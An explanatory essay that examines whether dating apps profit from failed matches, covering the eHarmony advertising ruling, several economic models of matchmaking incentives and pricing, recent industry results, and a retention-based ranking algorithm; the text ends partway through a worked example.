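In July 2017, a poster on the London Underground advertised eHarmony's "scientifically proven matching system". Lord Lipsey, joint chairman of a parliamentary group on statistics, complained about it, according to Global Dating Insights' *eHarmony Returns with Updated ‘Scientific’ Ad Following UK Controversy*. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority took the phrase to mean that studies had shown that using the service significantly increased people's chance of finding lasting love.

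eHarmony replied that it had built its algorithm on data from more than 50,000 married couples in 23 countries. It submitted a patent and two published studies. A patent protects an invention but doesn't show that it makes couples happier, so the case depended on the studies.

One of them had 19,131 married respondents, the same number as Cacioppo's survey. Couples who had met on eHarmony had the highest average satisfaction, but their lead wasn't statistically significant. They had also broken up more often than couples who met through email, online communities or messages on blogs, none of which used a matching algorithm.

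The other study found higher marital quality among eHarmony couples than among couples who met offline. But it drew its eHarmony couples from those who had told the company about their engagement or marriage after it offered incentives to do so, and happy couples are more likely to send in such news.

A more basic fault was that both studies included only people who had married, so they couldn't show what share of eHarmony's users had found lasting love. A service that worked for one user in a hundred could have produced the same satisfaction scores as one that worked for half. The regulator ruled the claim misleading and told eHarmony to stop using it without better evidence. *eHarmony banned from claiming dating site's matching system is 'scientifically proven'* (Gabbatiss, 2018) reported the decision on 3 January. The company said it "respectfully disagrees", according to BBC News' *Dating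 website eHarmony's 'scientific' match ad banned*, and later showed London's commuters a revised advertisement.

The ruling means that eHarmony hadn't proved its claim, not that its matching had failed. The regulator's test was also easier to pass in one respect than a test of the algorithm would be, because a service with a large pool of people who want to marry could improve its users' chances of lasting love even if it introduced them at random.

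## Why a service may profit from matches that fail

Suppose a woman pays a dating service $30 a month. If she finds a partner in her second month and leaves, the service earns $60. If her search takes eight months, it earns $240. But if her dates are so bad that she gives up after one month, it earns only $30. The service therefore earns the most in fees from her if she stays single but still hopes to find a partner through it.

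Three economic models show when this incentive would lead a service to make poor introductions. None uses data from a dating company, so they can show what would be profitable under certain assumptions, but not what any company does. All three also leave out messages and first dates, so two people who accept each other become a couple at once. In other models, with different prices or rivals, the conflict disappears.

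### Partners who keep users coming back

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the service pairs people up and knows in advance how much each user would value each partner. For Ken, this value *u* runs from 0 for a worthless partner to 1 for a perfect one. He returns to the service with probability *q*(*u*), which is zero at both ends because he gives up on the service after a worthless partner and has no reason to return after a perfect one. In between, *q* rises smoothly to a single peak and then falls.

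The simplest example is *q*(*u*) = *u*(1 − *u*). In each period when Ken is away, he returns with probability *q*, so in the long run he spends this share of his time on the service:

*q* / (1 + *q*)

Ken is on the service about 8 percent of the time with a partner worth 0.9 (*q* = 0.09), and 20 percent of the time, the maximum, with a partner worth 0.5 (*q* = 0.25). A service that wants as many active users as possible would therefore like to give everyone a partner worth 0.5.

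Suppose Ken and Mei are worth 0.9 to each other, as are Sho and Yui, while Ken and Yui are worth 0.5 to each other, as are Sho and Mei. A service designed to benefit its users would match Ken with Mei and Sho with Yui, which gives the four of them a total of 3.6. If it were designed to bring them back, it would choose the other two pairs, for a total of 2.0, or about 56 percent of what they could have had.

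Abeliuk and colleagues ask how low this percentage can go for any number of users with any preferences. They borrow the term "price of anarchy" from game theory for the worst case. With *q* = *u*(1 − *u*), they prove that users always keep at least 18 percent of the best possible total. To get this figure, they solve

*u*/2 = (1 − 2*u*) / (1 + *u* − *u*²)²

The solution is *u* = 0.363, and the guaranteed share is half of that, or about 18 percent. There is a limit to how bad the matches get because the service also loses users when it treats them very badly, so it gains a lot from improving the worst pairings. The guaranteed share would be higher if users kept coming back until they had better partners. For example, it rises to about 23 percent if *q* peaks at two-thirds instead of a half.

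The guarantee doesn't weaken as the service grows. Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019) called their results optimistic in an earlier draft with the same title, which counted the welfare of only one side of the market. Users might keep more than the guaranteed 18 percent, but a minimum that low would still allow a service to destroy most of the value it could create.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a perfect partner ends a user's business with the service. A perfect partner does end Ken's own subscription, but Ken may also recommend the service to his friends, which the model leaves out. Suppose his recommendations are worth 0.2 times *u*, so that a perfect partner would bring in as much business through his friends as Ken himself could ever provide. The most profitable *u* then rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. A perfect partner would be the most profitable choice only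 if Ken's recommendations were worth five times as much.

The service also has to know, before Ken meets a partner, whether that partner is worth 0.5 or 0.9 to him, and no service has shown that it can do this.

### Adding rivals

Users in this first version can only return to the same service or stay away. Abeliuk and colleagues then add competitors. When Ken wants to date again, he goes back to the same service with probability *u* and otherwise tries a rival, so the better his last partner was, the more loyal he is. Once he has left for a rival, he comes back with a small probability ε in each period. His share of time on the original service becomes

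*q* / (1 + *q* + *q*(1 − *u*)/ε)

The new term in the denominator is the cost of losing Ken. If ε is 0.1, a lost user stays away for ten periods on average, and the most profitable *u* is about 0.71. If ε is 0.01, he stays away for a hundred periods on average, and the most profitable *u* is about 0.90. With ε at 0.01, a partner worth 0.9 keeps Ken on the service 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for a partner worth 0.5. As ε approaches zero, the most profitable partner approaches a perfect one.

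This result depends on Ken recognising that a partner worth 0.5 is mediocre and blaming the service. That is plausible if his dates are obviously unsuitable, but less so if the relationship takes two years to go wrong. He also has to switch to a service owned by a different company, because someone who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still a customer of Match Group.

In the model, only one service chooses how to treat its users, and the number ε represents how strong its competition is. If every service offered mediocre partners, disappointed users would soon come back from the others. That would raise ε and give each service less reason to improve.

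### An experiment with slot machines

Abeliuk and colleagues also tested their idea on 287 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants played a game about mining planets, in which each planet worked like a slot machine with its own average payout. They played in groups of six, split evenly between two algorithms that each had 13 machines to assign.

The game lasted ten rounds. In each round, a participant could stay with the current machine, ask for a new one, or quit and collect 6 cents for each remaining round. Staying represented a lasting relationship, and asking for a new machine represented returning to the dating service. Two people under the same algorithm could not use the same machine at once. Some machines paid well for almost everyone, much as some people are widely popular.

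One algorithm assigned machines to maximise the participants' total payout. The other was designed to maximise the number of people who would ask for a new machine. It started with the formula *u*(1 − *u*) and updated the formula after each round, giving 85 percent of the weight to what participants had just done.

Participants under the engagement-seeking algorithm made at least 50 percent more requests for a new machine, with no significant change in how many quit. They earned slightly less than the average that random assignment would have produced, while participants under the other algorithm earned up to twice as much. The gap was largest when good machines were scarce. In that version, participants under the engagement-seeking algorithm earned on average exactly 6 cents a round, the same amount they could have received for not playing, although the algorithm had no information about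 that payment.

So an algorithm can learn from people's behaviour alone to give them just enough to keep them playing. But this algorithm knew the average payout of every machine for every player, which is far more than a dating service knows about couples. The players also faced no risk of rejection, had no better game to switch to, and were playing for a few cents. The size of the loss is therefore not a reliable estimate for dating apps.

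The experiment also contradicted the theory's assumption that very bad treatment drives users away. Participants who earned less than 6 cents often asked for another machine when they could have quit and earned more. In the model, users are protected because they would leave. If people keep trying after very bad results, the service risks less by giving them bad partners, and the proof of the 18 percent floor no longer applies.

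### Faster search and better information

A service could also profit from failed relationships by choosing not to get better at predicting who fits whom, even if it never deliberately picks bad partners. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) studies a monopolist that can improve either how quickly people meet or its information about their fit.

The model places everyone's tastes at random on a circle. The closer two people are, the better they suit each other, and nobody is more desirable than anyone else. The service knows only whether two people are within a certain distance of each other, and introduces them if they are. With better information, it can use a shorter distance.

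The model then follows each user through five steps:

1. A new user joins for free and waits to meet someone.
2. The two become a couple and leave the service.
3. They gradually learn how well they fit. They find out quickly if the fit is terrible, but take longer to tell a good one from an excellent one.
4. If the fit turns out to be worse than some threshold, either of them ends the relationship. Otherwise they stay together for good.
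5. Anyone who is single again can pay a fee to return.

Let γ be the chance that a couple stays together. An average user then has 1/γ − 1 failed relationships before one lasts, and pays the fee after each of them, so the service earns

(1/γ − 1) × fee

Suppose users pay only when they return after a failed match, and they keep returning until a match lasts. The average user then pays three times if a quarter of couples last and once if half do, and the service earns nothing if all of them last.

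Users can set their own threshold, so γ depends on how attractive it is to return. When search gets faster, people become pickier because they can find a new partner sooner, so more couples break up and the service earns more. Better information also makes returning more attractive, but it improves the fit of the partners people already have. Antler and colleagues prove that the improvement in fit has the stronger effect, so at any given fee, fewer people come back and the service earns less.

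The sums become simple if users are very patient, meaning that they care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The model's equations then reduce to

fee = *K*γ²

where *K* is proportional to the distance within which the service introduces people. A higher fee makes people settle for a worse fit, so more couples last. Putting this into the formula for income gives *K*γ(1 − γ), which is highest when γ is one half. The most profitable fee is therefore the one at which half of all couples break up.

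For example, let *K* be $400, and then suppose that better information halves the distance, which makes *K* $200.

| | Fee | Couples who last | Income per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original information | $100 | 50% | $100 |
| Better information, same fee | $100 | 71% | $41 |
| Better information, most profitable fee | $50 | 50% | $50 |

Better information halves the service's income, even after the service adjusts its fee. Users end up with people who suit them better and pay less to find them. But half of the couples still break up, because people with better prospects are less willing to settle, so the break-up rate alone doesn't reveal the improvement.

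Search speed makes no difference in this extreme case. When users are patient but not infinitely so, faster search raises the service's income and lowers its fee, so both the service and its users benefit. A profit-seeking service would therefore have a reason to invest in speed but not in judging fit, and a reason to ignore some of the information it already has. Antler and colleagues think this is consistent with how dating apps have developed, because the apps still show users huge numbers of people who are unlikely to suit them.

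A simpler explanation, however, is that services may be unable to predict compatibility, which is what fit means in this model. Researchers who have no subscriptions to sell have also largely failed to predict it before people meet. We therefore can't tell from poor predictions alone whether a company is unwilling or unable to make better ones.

The result depends heavily on the free first visit, because the service earns nothing from a user whose first relationship lasts. If the service could also charge newcomers, then in the patient case it would do best to charge everyone the full value of a lasting relationship at the start. Better information would raise that value and therefore the service's income. Real services fall somewhere between these cases, since free trials are common but many users also pay before they have met anyone.

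Antler and colleagues' results still hold if the service also earns a little from advertising. It then charges a lower fee because each returning user is worth more. Their model leaves out competition and word of mouth, either of which would give the service a reason to improve its predictions. A rival with better information could attract users by offering a better fit, and happy couples could bring in newcomers.

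### Recommending people who will say no

In the third model, from *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025), everyone agrees on who is desirable, and a monopolist service knows each person's desirability. The service doesn't need to predict compatibility. This is closer to what real services can do, because popularity is easier to predict than compatibility.

Each user of Gieselmann's service pays a fee every period and sees one recommended person. If both say yes, they leave as a couple. If either says no, both can pay again and see someone else. The service commits in advance to a rule for who sees whom, and users know what to expect from it.

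In the case with two kinds of user, suppose popular people have a value of 2 and ordinary people have a value of 1. Each person in a couple gets a benefit equal to the product of the partners' values. Two popular people get 4 each, two ordinary people get 1 each, and people in a mixed couple get 2 each. Pairing like with like gives the highest total, since two popular and two ordinary people get 10 between them, compared with 8 in mixed couples.

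Suppose one popular person and three ordinary people join each side of the market in every period, everyone pays a fee of 0.5, and we ignore the small chance that people drop out before finding anyone. If the service immediately paired popular people with each other and ordinary people with each other, everyone would leave after one period and the service would earn 0.5 × 4 = 2 from each side.

A dating service can earn more by making people wait. A popular woman who meets an ordinary man can accept him for a payoff of 2, or hold out for a popular man and a payoff of 4. If she has a probability *p* of seeing a popular man in each period, she expects to pay 0.5/*p* in fees while she waits. Holding out is then worth 4 − 0.5/*p*, which equals 2 when *p* is one quarter. The service can therefore show her ordinary men up to three quarters of the time before she would do better to accept one.

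An ordinary man such as Ken would accept a popular woman, but she will turn him down, so he can only leave with an ordinary woman, which is worth 1 to him. If he sees an ordinary woman with probability *p*, the search is worth 1 − 0.5/*p* to him, which falls to zero when *p* is one half. The service can therefore fill half of his recommendations with women who will say no.

These two limits are compatible. At any time, each side has four popular and six ordinary users, and in every period three of each kind see someone of the other kind. Popular people search for four periods on average and ordinary people for two. The service earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 from each side, two and a half times as much as it would from immediate good matches.

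The service also earns more than it would without any data. If it paired people at random and popular users accepted only each other, it would earn about 3.7. User data therefore raises its income by making the service worse. The table compares these rules with two others, in which the service can set its own fees. Users' gain is the total value of their partners minus the fees they pay.

| Rule | Fee | Periods of search (popular / ordinary) | Service's income | Users' gain |
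|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like at once | 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Random pairs | 0.5 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Most profitable rule at this fee | 0.5 | 4 / 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Most profitable common fee | 1.33 | 1 / 1 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Personal fees | 4 or 1 | 1 / 1 | 7 | 0 |

When the service can choose a single fee for everyone, it earns the most by charging 1.33 and pairing every popular person with an ordinary one. Nobody has to wait, but people are matched with the wrong partners. Ordinary users are willing to pay more than 1 for the chance of a popular partner, and popular users accept ordinary partners because they know the service will never show them anyone better.

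Mixed couples can also form at the lower fee. The service can push both groups to their limits only when there are three ordinary people for every popular one. If equal numbers of each joined, a third of the popular users would leave with ordinary partners under the most profitable rule at a fee of 0.5.

If the service can set a different fee for each person, it has no reason to mismatch anyone. It charges popular people 4 and ordinary people 1, pairs them correctly at once and keeps everything they gain. A service that matches people better can therefore leave them worse off. In this example, users do better with the deliberately slow service at a fee of 0.5 than with the perfect matchmaker that charges each of them as much as they will pay.

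A limit on what the service can charge creates the mismatches. Gieselmann mentions Apple's $999.99 cap on in-app purchases, which may be far less than a lifelong partner is worth to someone. Most people would also hesitate to pay an app a large sum in advance. If the service can't charge the full value of a good partner at once, it can collect more of that value by prolonging the search.

Advertising has a similar effect, because doubling the number of advertisements annoys users without doubling the income. Suppose the income in each period is the square root of the annoyance, and Ken will put up with four units of annoyance in total. The service would earn 2 by showing him all the advertisements in one period, but 4 by spreading them evenly over four periods. Gieselmann proves that a service with this kind of advertising income does better by mixing in some bad recommendations than by pairing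 like with like, as long as few enough users drop out.

### Where this model could fail

This model depends on monopoly even more than the other two do. A rival that charged the same 0.5 but paired people correctly at once would leave each popular user with a gain of 3.5 instead of 2, and each ordinary user with 0.5 instead of nothing, so everyone would want to switch. Gieselmann defends the assumption of monopoly by noting that Match Group owns many of the most popular apps and that, according to research from 2024, users hardly treat Tinder and Bumble as substitutes. But people can use both at once. Word of mouth would also hurt the slow service if users could tell that it was slow on purpose.

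In the model, users also pay a full period's fee for each recommendation. On a real app, a monthly subscriber can look at hundreds of profiles, so showing Ken three unsuitable women before a suitable one would delay him by only a few seconds. To make him pay for another month, the app would have to keep almost all suitable women off his screen for weeks, which would be harder to do and easier to notice.

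People also disagree about who is desirable, as the speed-dating studies showed. A woman who looks ordinary in the service's records may be the one a popular man wants, and he will leave the service with her instead of waiting. So the service can't control how long people search as precisely as the example suggests.

Still, a crude version of the strategy needs only an estimate of who will say yes. CoupLink has such an estimate, although its published score uses it to produce matches, not to prevent them. How other companies use their estimates is an empirical question. Gieselmann describes the evidence on matching platforms as mixed and cites a 2010 study by Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, which found that matches on a dating site were close to efficient. The study's data predate the large swiping apps.

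### Users who overestimate their chances

Even a service that can charge personal fees may gain from a longer search if some of its users are overconfident. In Gieselmann's extension, some ordinary people believe that they are popular and never learn otherwise. They reject other ordinary people and are rejected by popular ones, so they keep paying until they drop out for some other reason.

Suppose each user has a 5 percent chance of dropping out in every period. An overconfident user then pays for 19 periods on average. At a fee of 4, even someone who expected a popular partner would accept an ordinary one, so the service lowers the fee for popular people to about 1.9 to keep overconfident users searching. It earns less from people who really are popular, but it earns about 36 from each overconfident user, who gets no partner.

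With one popular user for every three ordinary ones, this pays off even when only about 2 percent of ordinary users are overconfident. Popular users gain because they still find each other at once and now pay less than half as much.

Gieselmann supports the assumption with research by Bruch and Newman, who found that most online dating users in several US cities contact people more desirable than themselves. These users may be optimistic, or they may be taking a sensible gamble, since a message takes little effort and occasionally works. The finding doesn't show that they would turn down someone as desirable as they are.

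The 2 percent figure also depends on people never learning from rejection. If overconfident users gave up after five periods, about 15 percent of ordinary users would need to be overconfident before the strategy became profitable. A company could keep them trying longer with occasional encouragement, such as a match that leads nowhere. The model has no such matches, but they are common on real apps, and users can't easily tell whether one is a sign of progress.

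## How competition and pricing change the incentive

Match Group denies that helping people find partners conflicts with making money from them. In Planet Money's February 2024 article *The dating app paradox*, a spokesperson said its business was "not driven by keeping users engaged on the apps" but by successful outcomes, because people with good experiences recommend its brands. Defenders of the apps can add that frustrated users also leave, and they don't recommend the service. A service also doesn't depend on any particular customer, because people are always turning 18, moving to new cities and breaking up.

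A little arithmetic shows how much these points are worth. Suppose *N* people subscribe each month without a recommendation. Each month a share *s* of subscribers leave with a partner and a share *f* give up. Everyone who leaves with a partner brings in *r* new subscribers. The number of subscribers settles where arrivals equal departures, which is at

*N* / (*f* + (1 − *r*)*s*)

Let *N* be 10,000 and *r* be 0.5, so that two successes bring in one newcomer.

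| | Leave with a partner each month | Give up each month | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matching | 5% | 15% | 57,100 |
| Better matching, same frustration | 10% | 15% | 50,000 |
| Better matching, fewer give up | 10% | 12% | 58,800 |

Better matching is profitable if word of mouth and reduced frustration together make up for the subscribers who leave because they found a partner. In the last row, every ten extra successes bring in five newcomers and keep six people from giving up, so the service gains or keeps eleven subscribers for the ten it loses.

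A constant supply of newcomers lets a service replace subscribers who leave after finding a partner, but it doesn't make those successful matches profitable. Doubling *N* doubles the number of subscribers in every row, so it doesn't change which row is best for the company.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, the marketing researchers Yue Wu and V. Padmanabhan recall a complaint from a senior executive in the recruiting industry. His firm's technology was so good that satisfied clients left faster than his sales team could replace them, so the firm decided to try something less effective. This is one anonymous story from another industry, but it shows a firm considering worse matching with the same motive that critics suspect dating apps of having.

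### What competition does to matching technology

*Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) models when matchmakers give in to this temptation. In the model, matchmakers choose how effective their technology is, knowing that customers who find someone stop paying.

They find that a matchmaker with more power over prices may offer worse technology, at least when customers value the service highly. Economists often expect the opposite, because a firm that can charge more for a better product has more reason to improve it. But a higher price also means that the matchmaker loses more profit when a customer finds a partner and leaves. Suppose better technology raises the share of customers who find a partner in their first month from 30 to 50 percent. A monopolist that makes a monthly profit of $20 per customer would lose $4 in second-month profit for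 each initial customer. A firm whose rivals have pushed its profit down to $2 would lose only 40 cents, and its better results can win customers from those rivals.

The network effect also pushes matchmakers towards worse technology. A dating service becomes more useful as more people join it, so a couple who leave reduce the choice for everyone who remains. This gives the matchmaker an additional reason to keep them. Wu and Padmanabhan advise some scepticism towards any service that advertises both the best technology and a very large number of singles.

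The incentive to improve matching also depends on how patient customers are. People who want to marry soon will pay a premium for a service that works quickly, while people in no hurry will stay with a cheaper, less effective one until they feel ready. If most customers are patient, even competing matchmakers gain little from better technology. Big swiping apps depend on the size of their user pools, and many of their users aren't in a hurry, so competition may improve these apps less than it would improve a marriage bureau.

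Wu and Padmanabhan don't accuse firms of deliberately providing bad technology, and they say a firm that satisfied nobody wouldn't last long. Their model is also very small, with only two periods and two users, as Cui and Hamilton (2022) point out in *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*. Cui and Hamilton add that competition helps users in the model because those users have perfect information about match quality. Real users don't have that information. Similarly, rival services in the model by Abeliuk and colleagues helped only because disappointed users knew which service was responsible.

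### Why a shorter list can sell

Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim (2017), in *Competing by Restricting Choice*, explain why one dating service need not take the whole market, as it would if people always preferred the largest pool. Their example is eHarmony, which charged over 25 percent more than Match.com even though it showed members no more than seven new candidates and Match.com let them browse thousands.

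Having more candidates helps Ken find someone he likes, but if the women also have more candidates, each is less likely to choose him. In a simplified version of this trade-off, everyone sees *n* candidates, values each one at random between 0 and 1, and can approach only their favourite. Two people become a couple if they approach each other. Ken's favourite is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) to him on average, and she picks him with probability 1/*n*. If being single is worth nothing to anyone, he can expect

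*n*/(*n* + 1) × 1/*n* = 1/(*n* + 1)

The chance of being accepted is a half with one candidate and an eighth with seven. People who are happier alone lose less if they are rejected, so they can be pickier. If everyone values being single at 0.6 and approaches only someone worth more than that, the best number of candidates is three. If they value it at 0.8, the best number is seven.

People who badly want a partner will therefore pay extra for a service that restricts choice on both sides. There they also meet others who badly want a partner, which further improves their chances. People who don't mind being single prefer the larger service, so both can survive.

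Halaburda and colleagues assume that the service picks candidates at random and cannot recognise compatibility. eHarmony's higher price is therefore weak evidence that its algorithm worked. The model also shows that withholding profiles can help users, since a user may benefit from a limit that applies to everyone.

### A monopolist with no reason to mismatch

The conflict can also disappear without competition. In *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, Wittbrodt (2026) finds that a monopolist seeking only to maximise revenue earns the most by pairing like with like.

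As in Gieselmann's model, users are either popular or ordinary, and they can tell which is which when they meet. But here the service can't tell them apart in advance, so it offers two plans, each with its own fee and mix of people to meet. Meetings take time to arrange, and either person can say no. Relationships end at random, and people then search again. Popular people gain more than ordinary people do from having a popular partner instead of an ordinary one.

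Companies often make a cheap product worse so that richer customers will pay for the expensive one. An airline might keep its economy seats cramped to sell business class. A dating service could try the same thing by introducing people on the cheap plan to partners who don't suit them. But every meeting involves two people, so if popular users on the expensive plan meet more ordinary users, ordinary users on the cheap plan must meet more popular ones. That makes the cheap plan more attractive to popular people, and the service has to lower the price of the expensive plan to keep them from switching.

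In the earlier example of Gieselmann's model, a popular person gains 4 from a popular partner and 2 from an ordinary one, while an ordinary person gains 2 from a popular partner and 1 from an ordinary one. Suppose there are equal numbers of popular and ordinary people, and everyone accepts the first person they meet.

| Share of each plan's meetings that are with the other kind | Fee for the cheap plan | What a popular person would gain by choosing it | Fee for the expensive plan | Income from one user of each kind |
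|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

Mixing lets the service charge ordinary users 0.25 more, but it has to charge popular users 0.75 less, partly because the expensive plan is now worse and partly because the cheap one is now more attractive to them.

Wittbrodt proves that the result holds even if people pay only while they are single, which would seem to give the service a reason to keep them searching. Such a fee makes people more willing to accept a partner, because accepting one ends the payments. Mixing still makes the search less valuable overall and the cheap plan more tempting, so the service can't make up for its lower fees by collecting them for longer.

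The service may still refuse to serve ordinary users at all. Without a cheap plan to switch to, popular users would pay 4 instead of 3. If there were three popular users for every ordinary one, the service would earn 12 by excluding ordinary users and 10 by serving everyone.

A dating service may also slow down the cheap plan by showing ordinary users fewer people each month. Unlike mixing, this needn't affect the expensive plan. Ordinary users will pay less for the slower plan, but it will also tempt popular users less, so the service can charge popular users more for the expensive one. Wittbrodt finds that this can be profitable when popular and ordinary people would turn each other down anyway. A free tier that shows only a few profiles a day could work in much the same way.

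### Why the models disagree

Wittbrodt and Gieselmann both study a monopolist, so competition doesn't explain why their conclusions differ. The main reason is pricing. Wittbrodt's service can charge whatever people are willing to pay for each plan, whereas Gieselmann's service gains from mismatch when something caps the fee.

Couples in Wittbrodt's model also break up at the same rate however well they suit each other, so the service can't earn more from bad matches that fail. In the model by Antler and colleagues, it can. Abeliuk and colleagues leave out fees and assume that the service maximizes its number of active users.

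Wittbrodt's result also requires ordinary people to be willing to accept each other. If they would rather hold out for someone popular, mixing can keep them single for longer, which leaves more of them available to popular users. The service may then profit from mismatch. The proof covers only two kinds of people, although Wittbrodt argues that the same mechanism would operate with more.

The most doubtful assumption for a dating app is that users know what each plan offers. Wittbrodt's service loses money if its matching gets worse, because people then pay less. But if Ken can't tell that his list has become worse, he will keep paying the same fee.

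### Paying monthly, in advance or on success

Cui and Hamilton compare a subscription with a single fee that covers the whole search. In their model, a subscriber keeps paying as long as the fee is no higher than the current value of a partner multiplied by the chance of finding one. The value of a partner falls over time as the user loses patience.

Suppose a partner is worth $1,000 to Ken when he joins, and that value falls by 10 percent a month. He finds someone at a rate of 5 percent a month, the service has two years' worth of candidates, and the service costs nothing to run. If the service charges the most profitable price, the model's equations give these results.

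| | Subscription | Single fee |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $22 a month | $314 |
| Longest time Ken searches | 8 months | 24 months |
| Chance that he finds a partner | 32% | 70% |
| Service's expected income | $142 | $314 |
| Ken's expected gain after fees | $84 | $0 |

A subscriber gives up once the next month no longer seems worth paying for, while someone who has already paid a single fee might as well continue. Cui and Hamilton prove that subscriptions always earn at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of what a single fee would. When running costs are low and finding a partner takes long enough, the single fee is more profitable and also gets more people into relationships. But the last row shows that Ken may not benefit, because a company that knows what a partner is worth to him can take the whole gain.

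The difference grows if the service can also choose whom Ken meets. In the model, a service that charges a subscription profits most by showing him the worst possible partners so that he stays longer, while one that charges a single fee profits most by finding him someone as quickly as possible.

However, a company that Ken has paid in advance has little reason to work for him afterwards. In the model, a quick result saves the company the cost of serving him for longer, but for an app that cost is close to zero. Cui and Hamilton acknowledge that advance payment needs regulation or some other way to hold the company to its promise.

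Selective Search, an expensive American matchmaking firm, sells a fixed number of introductions over a fixed period. Its website contrasts this with dating apps that profit from continuing fees. A client can easily check whether all the introductions took place, but not whether the firm chose them well, so the firm could fulfil the contract with people it found easily.

Charging for success brings a service's incentive closer to what most users want. Wu and Padmanabhan think a commission would align the matchmaker's interests with the client's better than a monthly fee, and Planet Money describes a hypothetical app that earns money only when people find someone and leave. Wittbrodt notes that marriage marketplaces frequently charge when a couple forms. It is practical to base a fee on a wedding because it is public and has a date, and a matchmaker who knows both families will hear about it.

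An app would have a harder time proving that it had succeeded, since it can't observe dates, and a couple who would owe it a fee for finding each other have a good reason to say that nothing came of theirs. Suppose a company needs $100 per member, a fifth of its members find a partner through it, and half of those admit it. It would have to charge each member who admits it $1,000, and the higher the fee, the more people would hide their relationships.

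Couples could also dispute whether an app brought them together. If Ken and Mei match on one app, never write to each other, and start talking months later at a friend's party, the app may charge a fee that neither thinks it has earned. Two apps might also claim a fee for the same couple.

A success fee can also create a new conflict of interest. A matchmaker who is paid when a client marries gains nothing if the client sensibly breaks off an engagement, so she may press the client to go through with it. She also has a reason to turn away people who will be hard to marry off, and little reason to care what happens after the wedding. Paying part of the fee several years later would reduce the pressure to marry quickly but also make the fee harder to collect.

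A monthly fee avoids most of these disputes because the company only has to show that it provided access. Users can also stop paying at any time, which gives them some protection against a service that does nothing for them. This helps explain why subscriptions are so common even though they give the company worse incentives.

### What the market's decline can show

If competition keeps dating companies honest, the industry's concentration is a concern. Cui and Hamilton cite an estimate that Match Group had 60 percent of the US dating app market in 2020. By early 2024 it owned at least 45 apps, according to Planet Money, and it had acquired several of them from rivals, including Hinge in 2018. Users unhappy with Tinder had moved to Bumble and later to Hinge, so many ended up back with the company they had left. Match Group denies that its acquisitions have harmed competition.

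The dating industry has lost customers despite its size. The number of people paying for Bumble fell by 16.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal*. The company was worth $14 billion when it went public in 2021, but only about $340 million in the week before it agreed in October to be sold, as trend.at's *Bumble für 1,3 Milliarden Dollar verkauft* (2026) reports. The sale had not closed by 19 November, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026).

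This supports the argument that a dating company can't rely only on revenue from people who fail to find a partner, because many of them stop paying. An analyst at the research firm M Science also told Reuters that Hinge had taken market share from Bumble among people with more serious intentions, as we would expect if services compete to satisfy users who want a relationship. But Hinge's reputation for relationships may come from its detailed profiles and marketing rather than from selecting partners better.

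Match Group is also losing paying users. Their number fell again in the third quarter, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026), yet dpa-AFX's *Match Group, Inc. Q3 Profit Climbs* (2026) reports that profit rose to $174.4 million. StockStory reported that the company's operating margin in the second quarter was 28.8 percent, up from 22.5 percent a year earlier, even though revenue fell slightly. A company can evidently lose customers for a while without losing profit, which weakens the pressure on it to win them back. The figures don't show whether higher prices, lower costs or something else made up the difference.

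None of these numbers measures how well the services match people. In the example at the start of this section, subscriptions would fall by 16.4 percent if 16.4 percent fewer newcomers joined. They would fall by about as much if the share giving up each month rose from 15 to 18.4 percent, or if the share leaving with a partner rose from 5 to 11.9 percent. The last change would be very good for users, but the company's accounts would show the same loss of subscribers.

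Several explanations have some evidence. SEXTECHGUIDE suggests that much of Bumble's original millennial user base has left the dating pool, some of them presumably because they had found partners. Reuters points to younger users who are tired of swiping and want to meet people in other ways. Bumble had also raised prices, changed its chief executive twice and dropped the rule that women must send the first message.

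An app can get worse without any change to its software. Planet Money suggests that dishonest users may drive out people looking for a relationship, much as bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. Those who leave then try a newer app, where the same thing happens.

To find out whether concentration harms matching, researchers would need to know how many users found lasting relationships before and after a change of ownership. Match Group's 2018 purchase of Hinge is an obvious case. They would have to compare similar users and account for Hinge's growth and other changes over the same years. Much of the data they would need is in Match Group's own records.

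## What dating services optimise in practice

Researchers who work with dating companies sometimes reveal what the companies want their rankings to increase. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) are unusually open, writing in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* that retention is the ultimate goal of most services that match people, because subscription income depends on it. Two of the seven researchers work at CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company.

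### Sending matches where they keep people on the app

Kishimoto and colleagues used data from a large, unnamed Japanese dating service with millions of registered users. They took people who had logged in during February 2025, counted each person's matches that month, and checked whether the person logged in again in March. People with few matches were much more likely not to return, and the first few matches made the most difference.

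A service that ranks profiles only by the chance of a match gives many of its matches to popular people, who would probably have stayed anyway. The researchers' algorithm, called MRet (short for "Matching for Retention"), sends them elsewhere:

1. It estimates a curve for each user, showing how their chance of staying rises with the number of matches they get.
2. When Ken opens the app, it takes each woman's chance of matching with him and works out how much this would raise his chance of staying.
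3. It adds the amount by which the same match would raise her chance of staying.
4. It ranks the women by the total.

Suppose a user with no matches this month has a 50 percent chance of staying, and one match would raise it to 70 percent. A user with ten matches has a 90 percent chance, and an eleventh would raise it to 90.5 percent. Ken and Yui have no matches, while Mei has ten. In the earlier example, Ken's chance of a match was 12 percent with Mei and 10 percent with Yui.

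| Woman shown to Ken | Gain in his chance of staying | Gain in her chance of staying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points | 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 points | 2.46 points |
| Yui | 0.10 × 20 = 2 points | 0.10 × 20 = 2 points | 4 points |

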